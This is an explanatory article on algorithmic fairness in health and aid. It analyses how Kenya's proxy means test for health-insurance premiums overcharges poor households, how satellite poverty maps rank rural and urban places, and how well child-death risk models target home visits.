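Let s₁ be the average score of sick people in a group and s₀ the average score of healthy people. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

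π·s₁ + (1 − π)·s₀ = π

Rearranging gives

s₀/(1 − s₁) = π/(1 − π)

If equalized odds hold at every threshold, sick people's scores have the same distribution in both groups, and so do healthy people's. That makes s₁ and s₀, and therefore the left side of the equation, the same in both. But the right side is 1/3 at a base rate of 25% and 3/2 at 60%, so both conditions can't hold. The only exceptions are equal base rates and a perfect model, which gives every sick person a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0. Otherwise, sensitivity and specificity can sometimes match at one threshold, but not at all of them.

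Suppose the clinic requires equalized odds and flags everyone whose marker is above 0.6, which gives a sensitivity and specificity of 73% in both groups. A marker of 0.6 means a 25% risk for a poorer person but a 60% risk for a richer one, so a poorer patient with a 40% risk would get a follow-up test and a richer patient with the same risk would not.

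## What happened when Kenya let a model set health insurance premiums?

Since October 2024, a model has set the price of public health insurance for millions of Kenyan households. The law requires everyone to join the scheme, including the poorer and rural people whom many phone apps and hospital tools don't reach. The main fairness question is whether the model sets their premiums correctly.

The Social Health Authority replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund as the scheme's operator. The old fund took contributions from salaries and let informal workers, such as street traders and day labourers, join for a flat Ksh 500 a month (just under $4). Everyone now owes 2.75% of their income. Employers deduct it from salaries, but according to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), 83% of Kenyan workers are informal and have no reliable record of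 what they earn. The Authority therefore estimates their income with a proxy means test.

allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026) reports that the law passed in six weeks, after three days of parliamentary scrutiny instead of 14. In July 2024 the High Court found that the public had too little say and struck down parts of the law. An appeal court put that ruling on hold, and the scheme started in October.

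### From a roof and a radio to a monthly bill

Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped develop proxy means tests in the 1990s for countries where few households have income or tax records. Analysts start with a survey that records each household's consumption and easily observed traits. They estimate how strongly each trait is associated with consumption, then use the resulting formula to estimate consumption for households that weren't surveyed.

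Kenya's formula comes from a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households. It uses 43 traits, with one set of weights for urban homes and another for rural ones:

log(consumption per person) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₄₃x₄₃

Each x is a household's answer, such as 1 if it has a radio and 0 if it doesn't. Linear regression chooses the weights, β, that minimize the sum of the squared errors across the surveyed households. The formula predicts the logarithm because a few households consume far more than the rest and would otherwise have too much influence on the weights. The household's total is presumably the prediction per person times the number of members.

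Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative newsroom, gives the example of a family of four in rural Murang'a County that lives on Ksh 11,000 a month. Their phone raises the formula's estimate of their income by Ksh 2,970, their electricity by 2,139 and their radio by 1,234, while their iron roof lowers it by 1,710. The formula puts their monthly income at Ksh 18,500, so they owe about Ksh 509 a month instead of the 303 they would owe on their actual income. The phone, which many health tools require, alone adds about Ksh 82 to the monthly bill.

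Some of the weights look backwards. In this example, a concrete floor lowers the estimate by Ksh 2,338 and mud walls raise it by Ksh 126. This is normal in regression, because a weight measures what a trait adds after the formula has accounted for the other 42, so it can have the opposite sign from the one a family would expect. But it makes a bill very hard to explain or dispute.

### How journalists rebuilt the formula

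The Authority did not publish the list of traits. In August 2025, Africa Uncensored requested the list and the weights under Kenya's access-to-information law. The Authority replied in November, only after the Ombudsman ordered it to. It disclosed the traits, the survey and the type of formula, but not the weights.

That was enough for journalists to build a close copy of the formula. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) presents their investigation, carried out with Africa Uncensored and the Guardian. They obtained the survey data, estimated the weights from 80% of the households, and tested the formula on the other 20%. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work.

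The usual measure of such a formula is R², the share of the variation in consumption that the predictions explain. Lighthouse Reports found an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones, so more than half of the variation among rural households remains unexplained. These results are broadly in line with proxy means tests in other countries.

The formula overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was about right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the richest. People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) misreported this result as meaning that 80% to 90% of people would be overcharged, but the 80% applies only to the poorest households.

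The investigation also measured the exclusion error, the share of poor households that the formula classifies as not poor (one minus its sensitivity for detecting poverty). This error was 39% among the poorest 40% of households and more than half among the poorest quarter.

Some poor households were more likely to be missed than others:

- those with electricity
- those whose head had finished secondary school
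- those made up mostly of women
- those in better-off counties.

Each of these traits goes with higher consumption on average, so the formula raises its estimate for every household that has one, including the poor ones. Lighthouse Reports describes a young farmhand in Meru County who lives alone in a rented home and eats less than she would like. The formula puts her income at nearly twice its true level, partly because she has electricity and finished high school. By the same logic, the formula is more likely to correctly classify poor families who lack these traits, such as one in a remote county with no electricity.

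The copy may differ from the Authority's model, because the Authority may have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions in ways it did not disclose. Real applicants also answer the questions themselves, or with a health worker's help, and may make mistakes, although the Authority says it tries to fill in answers from government databases. A family that forgot some purchases when surveyed, or was having an unusually bad month, looks poorer in the data than it normally is, so part of the apparent overcharging may come from errors in the survey figures. The overall pattern is much less open to doubt, because it follows from the R² values by simple algebra.

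### Why the poorest pay too much

Let y be a household's actual log consumption and ŷ the formula's prediction. Least squares leaves errors, y − ŷ, that are uncorrelated with the predictions. (If they were correlated, a change in the weights would make the errors smaller.) It follows that

Cov(ŷ, y) = Cov(ŷ, ŷ) + Cov(ŷ, y − ŷ) = Var(ŷ)

Since R² = Var(ŷ)/Var(y), a straight line fitted to a plot of predictions against actual values has the slope

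Cov(ŷ, y)/Var(y) = R²

So a household's predicted consumption is, on average, only R² times as far from the mean as its actual consumption, an effect called regression toward the mean. If log consumption follows a bell curve, a household 1.5 standard deviations below the mean is poorer than about 93% of households. The rural formula places such a household, on average, 0.46 × 1.5 = 0.69 standard deviations below the mean, and the urban formula places it 0.66 × 1.5 = 0.99 below.

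To convert this into money, we assume that log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6. The rural error is then (1.5 − 0.69) × 0.6 = 0.486 on the log scale, and e^0.486 = 1.63, so the formula overstates the household's income by about 63%. The urban figure is 36%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the figures would be 50% for rural households and 29% for urban ones, and with 0.7 they would be 76% and 43%. The table uses 0.6.

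| Household's actual position | Typical error, rural | Typical error, urban |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | +91% | +50% |
| 1.5 below | +63% | +36% |
| 1 below | +38% | +23% |
| At the mean | 0% | 0% |
| 1 above | −28% | −18% |
| 2 above | −48% | −34% |

The same reasoning predicts how many poor households the formula would overcharge. Assuming bell curves, the formula would overestimate consumption for about 95% of rural households and 86% of urban ones that are 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. This fits well with the investigation, which found that the formula overcharged 80% of poor households and counted another 16% as charged about right.

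Rural people fare worse because the rural formula has a lower R². The model overstates a poor rural household's income by well over one and a half times as much as it does for an urban household in the same relative position. One probable reason is that possessions vary less in villages, which makes them a weaker guide to who is better off. Another is that a farming family's income depends heavily on the harvest, which the model can't infer from the family's roof or radio.

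A more sophisticated algorithm would not get rid of the pattern, which Lighthouse Reports blames on linear regression. The best possible prediction from a given set of traits also has errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the same algebra applies. A different method helps only if it raises R².

Calibration does not protect the poorest either, although it seems the natural goal for a model that sets a price. If the rural formula predicts the same consumption for a hundred households, their actual consumption will average about that amount, but the poorest of the hundred will still pay too much and the richest too little. The designers could stretch the predictions by dividing each one's distance from the mean by R². Predictions for the poor would then be right on average, but individual errors would grow. With the same assumption about the spread, a typical rural prediction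 would be off by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 1.6.

Kenya's designers knew about the problem. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that they had to choose between classifying the poor and the rich correctly, and that the government chose the rich. He reasoned that a rich person billed too little would never come forward, but a poor person billed too much could appeal. This argument depends on an appeal system that works. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, used the automated appeal line, and it turned her down without giving a reason. The formula that the journalists rebuilt also underestimates most of the richest households, so the choice doesn't seem to have achieved its aim.

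### The minimum payment

The minimum premium is Ksh 300 a month per household, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checkers Africa Check. A household that earns less than about Ksh 10,900 a month (300/0.0275) therefore pays more than 2.75% of its income even if the model predicts that income perfectly. The table also shows what happens if the model overstates income by 63%, as in the rural example.

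| True monthly income (Ksh) | Payment with a perfect prediction | Payment if income is overstated by 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 300 (7.5%) | 300 (7.5%) |
| 6,000 | 300 (5.0%) | 300 (5.0%) |
| 8,000 | 300 (3.8%) | 359 (4.5%) |
| 10,000 | 300 (3.0%) | 448 (4.5%) |
| 15,000 | 413 (2.75%) | 672 (4.5%) |

The minimum premium affects the very poorest families more than the model does. A family on Ksh 6,000 pays the Ksh 300 minimum whether or not the formula gets its income right. Families with somewhat higher incomes lose more from prediction errors, because an accurate test would give them a lower bill.

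The share of income that a premium takes also depends on household size. Grace, a health volunteer in a poor part of Nairobi, told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers have to pay Ksh 650 a month. The newsroom calculates that this can be 10% or more of income for people below the poverty line. The 2021 lines were Ksh 3,947 a month in rural areas and Ksh 7,193 in towns. Lighthouse Reports calls these household figures, but they are evidently per person, like the consumption that the formula predicts. Ksh 650 is 9% of the urban line for someone who lives alone. A family of four at the same line would have up to Ksh 28,800, so Ksh 650 would be about 2.3% of its income. The 10% figure therefore holds for people who live alone and for families far below the line, but not for everyone who counts as poor.

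The timing of payments can be as harmful as their size. The Elephant, a Kenyan magazine that published the investigation, reports that Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living, avoided the scheme until she broke her leg. The hospital told her she needed to pay Ksh 7,800, a full year's premiums, before her operation. Friends raised less than half. She had the operation a week later but has not been able to afford further payments or aftercare.

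### The consultants' warning and their fix

IDinsight, a consultancy that the government hired to examine the system in 2024, warned before the launch that the formula was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It criticised the 2021 survey for covering too many middle-income households and too few in pockets of deep poverty, and for predating several economic shocks. It expected that without new data, the formula would keep miscalculating what poorer households owed.

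No new national data existed, so IDinsight proposed changes to the model. A logistic regression model would first sort households into low, middle and high income, and further models would then place each household in a narrower income band. Fixed rules would override some results, for instance by placing any household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work in the Ksh 5,000 to 10,000 band. IDinsight estimated a 7% improvement for low-income households but did not guarantee that the model as a whole would be better.

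Lighthouse Reports rebuilt this version and found that it placed 47% of households in the correct income band, compared with 54% for the original formula. Some families who should have paid the minimum of Ksh 300 would have paid Ksh 800 or more.

The two results come from different data, which may explain some of the gap between them. IDinsight had collected new data, partly because the 2021 survey was out of date, whereas Lighthouse Reports tested the changes on that survey. A fix designed for 2024 might work better on households in 2024 than on households in 2021. Even so, an improvement of 7% is small compared with the errors in the earlier table. IDinsight told the journalists that it had provided recommendations and new data to reduce overcharging, and that improving the model's overall performance was not part of its job.

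It isn't clear which version is in use. IDinsight reported that it delivered the code to the health ministry in September 2024, but more than a year later the Authority told the journalists that it used the original formula.

### What the Authority's reply shows

The Authority responded two days after the investigation appeared. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports the Authority's main figure, that 92% of assessed households pay Ksh 850 a month or less. Dividing a household's payment by 0.0275 gives the income the model must have predicted for it.

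| Monthly payment (Ksh) | Share of assessed households | Implied predicted income (Ksh) |
|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | up to about 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | about 18,200–30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | about 36,400–127,200 |
| Above 3,500 | 0.4% | above about 127,300 |

These figures describe the bills but don't show whether the right households got them. A household that actually earns Ksh 10,000 and falls in the second band pays between 5% and 8.5% of its income and counts towards the 92%. Regression toward the mean would also bunch households this way, with few at high payments. To test the claim, the Authority would have to visit a random sample of assessed households, measure what they consume, and compare it with the model's prediction.

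The figures also show that about 55% of assessed households pay more than the Ksh 500 that informal workers paid under the old fund. The new payments are compulsory, while joining the old fund was voluntary.

The Authority's comparison with the old system is more persuasive. It pointed out, according to People Daily, that someone earning Ksh 10,000 used to pay 5% of their income, while someone earning Ksh 1 million paid 0.17%. A flat fee is hard on the poor. Even if the model overstates its income by 63%, a household earning less than about Ksh 11,200 now pays less than the old Ksh 500. But the extra money from high earners comes largely from people with salaries, whose income the Authority already knows. The country could charge them 2.75% without asking other households about their housing.

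### Why the design study reported lower errors

The designers had published much better results than the journalists found. In *Social protection in Kenya* (2025), a working paper from the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER, Ng'ang'a and the same David Khaoya describe a proxy means test for the health ministry. They used lasso, a form of linear regression that drops traits that add little to the prediction. These are the paper's error rates beside those from the investigation.

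| Group to identify | Exclusion error, design study | Inclusion error, design study | Exclusion error, investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 25% | 2.7% | 29.7% | over 50% |
| Poorest 40% | 25.9% | 28.7% | 39% |

"Inclusion error" has two meanings. Lighthouse Reports uses it for the share of non-poor households that a test classifies as poor. Others use it for the share of households classified as poor that are actually non-poor, which is also called leakage. Suppose 400 of 1,000 households are poor, and a test classifies 400 as poor, of which 290 are. It has missed 110 poor households and wrongly included 110 others. Exclusion error and leakage are both 110/400, or 27.5%, but inclusion error as Lighthouse Reports defines it is 110/600, or about 18%.

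Exclusion error and leakage are equal whenever the number of households a test classifies as poor equals the number that are poor. The design study's two rates for the poorest 40% are nearly equal, which suggests that it ranked households by predicted income and took roughly the lowest 40%. The investigation apparently counted a household as poor only if its predicted consumption fell below a fixed line in shillings. Since predictions bunch around the mean, fewer than 40% of them fall below that line, and the test misses more poor households.

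This difference explains only part of the 13-point gap. Assuming bell-curve distributions, an R² of 0.46 gives an exclusion error of about 32% by ranking and 37% by a fixed line, while an R² of 0.66 gives about 24% and 27%. The choice of definition therefore changes the result by only three to five points. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the two models or the households tested. Ranking is the better test for a programme that can fund a fixed number of households, but the fixed line is more relevant to premiums because the bill depends on the predicted amount in shillings.

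The 2.7% is much harder to accept. With an R² in this range, a test would have to classify between about 60% and 75% of all households as poor to miss only 2.7% of the poorest quarter. Its inclusion error would then be at least 48% by either definition, rather than 29.7%. The 2.7% may be a mistake or may use some other definition. In May 2026, the month the investigation appeared, UNU-WIDER withdrew the paper at its authors' request, without giving a reason in the notice.

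### Would another scheme be fairer?

Proxy means tests have drawn criticism for decades. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian government's aid agency in which such tests missed between 44% and 71% of poor households in four countries. Kenya's exclusion error of 39% is below that range, though the studies may differ in whom they counted as poor. Supporters reply that governments with limited money need some way to choose whom to help, and that other methods also make mistakes. Lighthouse Reports did not compare the Kenyan formula with any other method, so its findings don't show which would be best.

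KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024), a policy brief from a Kenyan research programme, sets out the main options for choosing whom to subsidise. A universal scheme covers everyone, or everyone in a group such as children under five, but spends money on people who could pay. Geographic targeting covers everyone in a poor area. It is easy to run but includes better-off residents and would miss poor people in rich areas. Researchers now use satellite images as well as surveys to estimate where poverty is. Community targeting asks local leaders to name the poor, which uses knowledge that questionnaires miss but lets powerful people favour their friends.

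Kenya has tried some of these. In 2020–21 the government set out to pay premiums for a million poor households. Some counties chose them with a proxy means test, while others relied on health volunteers and village elders. The scheme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed the required biometric registration, and many did not know they were covered. Politicians influenced some of the lists to reward supporters. The brief draws on interviews with national and county officials, which *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim, Mbau and colleagues, 2026) reports more fully. An earlier subsidy, which began in 2014, picked households from the government's list of the poor, but an assessment cited in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the National Health Insurance Subsidy Programme* found that 65% of the people the subsidy helped were in the wealthiest groups. So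 dropping the formula would not stop poor households from being wrongly excluded if officials still chose who is poor.

The new scheme still promises to pay premiums for households that are too poor to contribute, and it uses proxy means testing to find them. When the test misses one of these households, the family is billed for premiums that the scheme should cover. One way to limit the harm would be to pay for far more people than the poorest few. The earlier programme's long-term target was five million poor households. Covering that many at the minimum premium of Ksh 300 a month would cost Ksh 18 billion a year (5,000,000 × 300 × 12), compared with the Ksh 6 billion the government allocated for the first million at the old rate.

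Whether to drop the informal-sector premiums depends largely on how much money they bring in. If they pay for a large share of care, dropping them would leave hospitals short of money. If few people pay, the government would lose little by dropping them, and the cost of assessing millions of households and chasing them for payment is harder to justify.

### How many people pay

President William Ruto told parliament on 18 November 2026 that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered, up from about eight million under the old fund in 2022. The guide on allAfrica disputes the comparison, because official data put the old fund's membership in June 2022 at about 15.5 million principal members and 14.5 million dependants. People who register do not necessarily pay premiums.

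The Authority's report for the period to 31 March 2026 lists 30.1 million registered people, of whom 16.8 million are principal members and the rest dependants. Only 4.78 million people, or 28% of principal members, were active contributors. This percentage is a better measure than the share of all registered people who pay, about one in six, because dependants don't owe their own premiums. The number of contributors seems to have changed little by August, when Kahenda published *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*.

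Payment is probably much rarer among informal members, whose premiums the model sets. Of the principal members, 4.2 million had formal jobs and 12.6 million were informal. Employers deduct contributions from formal members' salaries. If nearly all of those members paid, only about 600,000 informal members did, or one in 20. The true share could be higher, because some employers don't pay what they owe and some formal members may have lost their jobs. A bill that is too high gives a family a reason to put off paying, but the low rate does not prove that the model's errors drive people away. Some may distrust the scheme, and others may wait until they are ill, as Peris Nduta did.

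The scheme's future depends on politics as well as technical questions. In July 2026, Ruto abandoned means-tested funding for university students in favour of funding for all. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator, Boni Khalwale, asked him to reconsider the health scheme too. The university decision is a weaker precedent than it seems, because Ruto said the student model had nearly closed most universities, not that it had misjudged who was poor. Khalwale also wanted to bring back the old fund, whose flat fee was hardest on the poorest.

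Ruto has defended the health scheme against opposition proposals to scrap it, and in late November the health ministry repeated its argument that pooled contributions protect vulnerable households. The Authority has also been trying to get more people to pay. allAfrica's *SHA Commences Door-to-Door Nationwide Registration and Compliance Drive* (2026) describes home visits from 16 November to 15 December 2026, in which staff help people register, check their payment records and offer flexible ways to pay. Smaller instalments could help families who can't raise a year's premium at once, but they wouldn't reduce the total.

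## Do poverty maps and risk scores send help where it is most needed?

A government that can't reliably tell which households are poor can instead send a clinic, a vaccination team or free insurance to a poor district and serve everyone there. To do that, it has to know which places are poor. Household surveys visit only a small share of villages, and Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Poverty Mapping* that surveys are often sparsest where deprivation is worst. Models can use satellite images to estimate poverty in the places that surveys miss.

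### From a satellite image to a map

Developers of poverty maps usually start with a DHS survey. They average the wealth scores of the households interviewed in each village or city neighbourhood and pair the result with a satellite image of the surrounding area. A model learns which features of the images, such as roads, dense buildings or lights at night, go with a higher score. It can then estimate the wealth of any place that a satellite has photographed. The match between images and scores is slightly imprecise because the DHS Program protects privacy by moving each published location at random, by up to 2 km in towns and usually up to 5 km in the countryside.

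In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) mapped all of Africa this way for 2015 and 2025, in squares 6 km wide. They first trained their model, Tempov, on three million pairs of images showing the same settlement in two seasons, to teach it to ignore seasonal changes such as fields turning green. They then adjusted it using surveys from 34 African countries. The model explained 63% of the variation in wealth (R² = 0.63).

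Tempov ranked a country's places almost as well when that country was left out of training, but it estimated their absolute wealth less accurately. It could therefore help a ministry choose among its own districts, but it would be a poorer guide for a donor choosing between countries. After training on an old census of Malawi, it did about as well with 144 newly surveyed places as other models did with ten times as many. Needing less survey data matters more now that funding for DHS and similar surveys is shrinking.

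A ministry that builds clinics in the poorest squares first also needs a population map, because a map of average wealth does not show how many poor people live in each square. In an invented example, 400 of the 500 people in a remote square are poor, as are 4,000 of the 20,000 people in a square on the edge of a city. Using the wealth map alone, the ministry would put the remote square first, although a vaccination team would reach ten times as many poor people in the other square.

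Some health ministries already plan with data of this kind. *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (2025) describes a tool, built with the health ministry, for deciding which health posts to upgrade next. Ethiopia plans to upgrade or build more than 2,000 posts at $300,000 to $400,000 each, or at least $600 million before staff and equipment. Regional planners can set rules for how the tool distributes the posts. A follow-up, *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), uses language models to include experts' preferences.

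*Evidence based targeting of districts for active surveillance* used maps of housing quality and average household wealth to help choose which districts in Ghana to search for neglected skin diseases. The survey had no households in 11 of the country's 260 districts, so the researchers gave each of those the average wealth of its neighbours. This would make a district much poorer than its neighbours look better off than it was.

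### Ten countries, urban and rural

The most detailed fairness test of satellite maps is by Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*. They used surveys from Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country they trained a simple linear model on three-quarters of the surveyed places and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits.

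The main measure of accuracy was rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts places in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the truth. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country, the correlation for urban places, rural places or both was well below the national one. Rural places were harder to rank in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and urban places were harder in the other seven countries, including Kenya and Nigeria.

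The national figures look better because the models rely heavily on detecting whether a place is a town. Towns are richer on average and easy to recognise from above. In Honduras, a model that only estimated how likely a place was to be urban had a rank correlation with wealth of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the model trained to predict wealth. In Kenya the gap was larger (0.55 and 0.77), so the Kenyan wealth model had evidently learned more than the difference between town and country.

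The models overestimated wealth in rural areas and underestimated it in urban ones in all ten countries. The same regression toward the mean causes poor Kenyans to be overcharged for health insurance. These errors affect aid only if they change which places rank as poorest, so Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme that helps the poorest 20% of places in each country. The table gives the percentage of the chosen places that were rural.

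| Country | Chosen by survey | Chosen by satellite model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4 | 92.4 | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9 | 84.7 | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7 | 96.3 | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 90.9 | 87.6 | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1 | 90.7 | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 90.2 | 88.5 | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 96.5 | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0 | 99.3 | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0 | 52.1 | +2.1 |
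| Philippines | 90.3 | 93.6 | +3.3 |

Rural places lost part of their share of aid in eight countries. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth and urban life are less closely linked, the models passed over poor urban areas, probably because they had learned to associate buildings and roads with wealth. Urban places in the Philippines lost a larger proportion of their aid than rural places did in any country. Their share fell from 9.7% to 6.4%, a loss of about a third, whereas rural places in Peru lost about 5% of theirs.

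The shift between town and country is small compared with the errors within each. The national programmes found only 54% to 71% of the places that were truly among the poorest 20%. If Kenya's programme did as well as the best of these and chose 1,000 places, it would miss 290 of the poorest 1,000. At least 199 of those would be villages, since 909 of the poorest 1,000 are rural and the programme would find only 710 of the 1,000. Yet the table would show a rural shortfall of just 33, because the programme would help other, less poor villages instead. The places missed would therefore typically be very poor villages that look much like their better-off neighbours from above.

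These simulations count places rather than people. The random splits also let the model train on places close to the ones it was tested on, which probably makes its performance look better than it is.

### Two corrections

One of the two repairs Aiken and colleagues tried adds a fixed amount to every rural prediction and another to every urban one, so that each group's average matches the surveys. This often brought the rural share of aid closer to the right level. But it raises the rural share everywhere, which moved the share further from the right level in the Philippines and the United States and gave rural areas too much in Mexico.

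The other repair sets the rural and urban shares of aid according to how many of the poorest places in the survey data are rural. These shares matched those based on surveyed wealth, within the margin of error, in all ten countries.

Both repairs depend on knowing which places are rural. When the researchers guessed this from the satellite images, neither repair helped much, probably because the guess relied on the same visual signs as the wealth estimate. Official labels are an imperfect substitute because countries define "rural" very differently. Neither repair changes how villages rank against each other, so a programme that serves only rural areas would choose the same villages as before and make the same mistakes.

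### What newer maps have added

Recent research has paid more attention to how uncertain each estimate is. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It predicts a wealth score from 0, for a household with none of the listed possessions, to 100, for one with all of them. Its R² of 0.75 is near the top of published results. But the range needed to contain a neighbourhood's true score nine times in ten was typically 29 points wide. Around the average score, that range runs from 18 (basic floors and few possessions) to 47 (a television and a refrigerator).

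With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's best guesses missed 20% of poor neighbourhoods and wrongly counted 13% of the others as poor. Pettersson and colleagues then had the model classify a neighbourhood only if the whole predicted range fell on one side of the line. They used a separate set of surveyed neighbourhoods to adjust the ranges until each kind of error was 5%. The model could then classify 69% of neighbourhoods, leaving the other 31% for interviewers to visit.

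In simulated aid programmes for 17 countries, this mix of map and survey gave each eligible neighbourhood more money on average than sending aid everywhere or surveying everywhere. The comparison with surveying everywhere is a little unfair, because the simulated budget was exactly the cost of a full survey, which left nothing to give away. With a larger budget, a full survey would do much better.

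Aid mostly went straight to poor rural areas, while many smaller cities got a survey first. But the limit on missed neighbourhoods applies to the whole country, not to each group within it. If 100 of 1,000 poor neighbourhoods are urban and the method misses 50, all 50 could be urban, which would be half of the poor urban neighbourhoods. Pettersson and colleagues suggest setting separate limits for such groups where there are enough survey data, but have not tested this.

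Shrunken estimates also cause trouble after the aid has gone out. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, show that if a map's predictions follow

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m

with k below 1, then any gain measured from the map also shrinks by the factor k. If k is 0.75 and a programme raises wealth by 8 points, the map will show a gain of 6. The simplest correction subtracts m from each prediction and divides by k, which needs no new survey. It gives a fairer measure of what a programme achieved, but it leaves the ranking of places unchanged, so it would not change which villages a ministry chose.

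Poverty maps may be least accurate for the poorest places, which aid programmes most need to find. *Human bias and CNNs' superior insights in satellite based poverty mapping* (Sarmadi, Wahab and colleagues, 2024) compared a model with 102 researchers and practitioners at sorting 608 surveyed places in Tanzania into five wealth classes. The model put 50% in the right class and the people 27%, although the people had sharper images. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.71 at telling the richest class from the rest but only 0.19 for the poorest. One likely reason is that the poorest places differ in ways a satellite can't see, such as whether a family owns a radio.

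The other study, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026), covers Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. Its model, which combined satellite data with mobile phone records, identified 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions, while a ranking by night-time lights alone identified 45%. The researchers could not rule out that part of the model had learned from the test areas, so the 83% may be somewhat high. Errors were 10.8% larger in divisions whose wealth differed from their neighbours', such as a poor settlement beside a prosperous town.

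The team also checked the poverty measure the model learned from, an index of possessions and housing. When they ranked 331 larger divisions by this index, the poorest 25 included only 17 of the 25 divisions with the most people below the consumption poverty line. A map that reproduced the index perfectly would therefore still miss the other eight.

### Women's households in Ghana

A place's average wealth can also hide differences between its households. *Equitable AI* (Goodman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) used Ghana's 2014 DHS to train one model on the average wealth of male-headed households in each place and another on the average wealth of female-headed households. The R² was 0.85 for male-headed households and 0.75 for female-headed households.

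The survey had 8,008 male-headed households and 3,827 female-headed ones, so the women's averages came from fewer interviews and were noisier. When the researchers randomly dropped households until the numbers matched in each place, the gap between the men's and women's models roughly halved, because the men's model got worse and the women's hardly changed. Interviewing more female-headed households would probably close part of the gap, but the cause of the rest is unclear.

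The wealth index may not suit women's households either. Its weights come from all households, most of which have a male head, and in Ghana men's households own different things from women's. For example, 39% of men's households own a bicycle, compared with 12% of women's. Goodman and colleagues recalculated the weights from female-headed households alone. The standard index put 25% of those households in a higher wealth fifth than the new one did, and only about 7% in a lower one, so it may overstate women's wealth. Some of the shift could also come from ranking women's households against each other instead of against everyone. "Female-headed" is also a rough category, since most households contain both men and women who contribute to what the household owns.

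### Is poverty the right target?

Even a perfect poverty map would not show where children are most likely to die. *Better individual-level risk models can improve the targeting and life-saving potential* tests how closely poverty matches the risk of child death, using DHS data on births in 22 African countries. For each country, the researchers trained models on 80% of the births and tested them on the other 20%. One model used only the family's wealth and gave each tenth of the wealth distribution its own death rate. The other averaged the predictions of four kinds of model that used up to 25 facts available before birth, such as the mother's age and schooling, local malaria and whether an older sibling had died.

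On average, the tenth of births rated riskiest accounted for 12% of infant deaths when births were rated by wealth alone and 21% when they were rated by the fuller model. The table applies these figures to an invented country with 100,000 births and 6,000 infant deaths a year. It assumes, as the study does in one example, that a visit prevents 5% of the deaths that would otherwise occur.

| Births visited | How the programme chooses | Deaths expected among them | Deaths prevented |
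|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At random | 600 | 30 |
| 10,000 | Wealth alone | 720 | 36 |
| 10,000 | Fuller model | 1,260 | 63 |
| 20,000 | Wealth alone | 1,440 | 72 |
| 20,000 | Fuller model | 2,040 | 102 |

For a programme that can visit one household in ten, the better model saves nearly twice as many lives at the same cost. But it still leaves 79% of the deaths among households that nobody visits. Doubling the number of visits would do slightly more good than improving the model, even if the programme kept choosing households by wealth.

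Results varied widely by country. In Senegal, the tenth of children rated riskiest accounted for 11% of deaths under the wealth model and 32% under the fuller model. In Rwanda, the wealth model did better, at 24% against 21%. Results for single countries are shaky. Rwanda's test data would have included only about 34 deaths, so the difference there is about one child. In Tanzania, the tenth that the wealth model rated riskiest accounted for just 3% of deaths, less than the 10% expected by chance. With so few deaths, the model had probably picked out a wealth group that happened to have a high death rate in the training data. A smoother wealth model might have done a little better than 12% overall.

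The fuller model also needs more data, which someone has to collect from each pregnant woman, so a woman who never meets a health worker can't be scored. One of its most useful predictors, the earlier death of a sibling, can't apply to a first child. The study reports its results by country and not by wealth, so they don't show whether the model finds the riskiest births as well among the poor as among the rich.

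A patient at high risk won't necessarily benefit much from a visit, because a visit may do little about some causes of death. Economists have found a similar tension in anti-poverty programmes. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) used a charity's cash transfers in Kenya to compare choosing the most deprived households with choosing those that would gain most. They concluded that choosing by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the government cared extremely strongly about redistribution.

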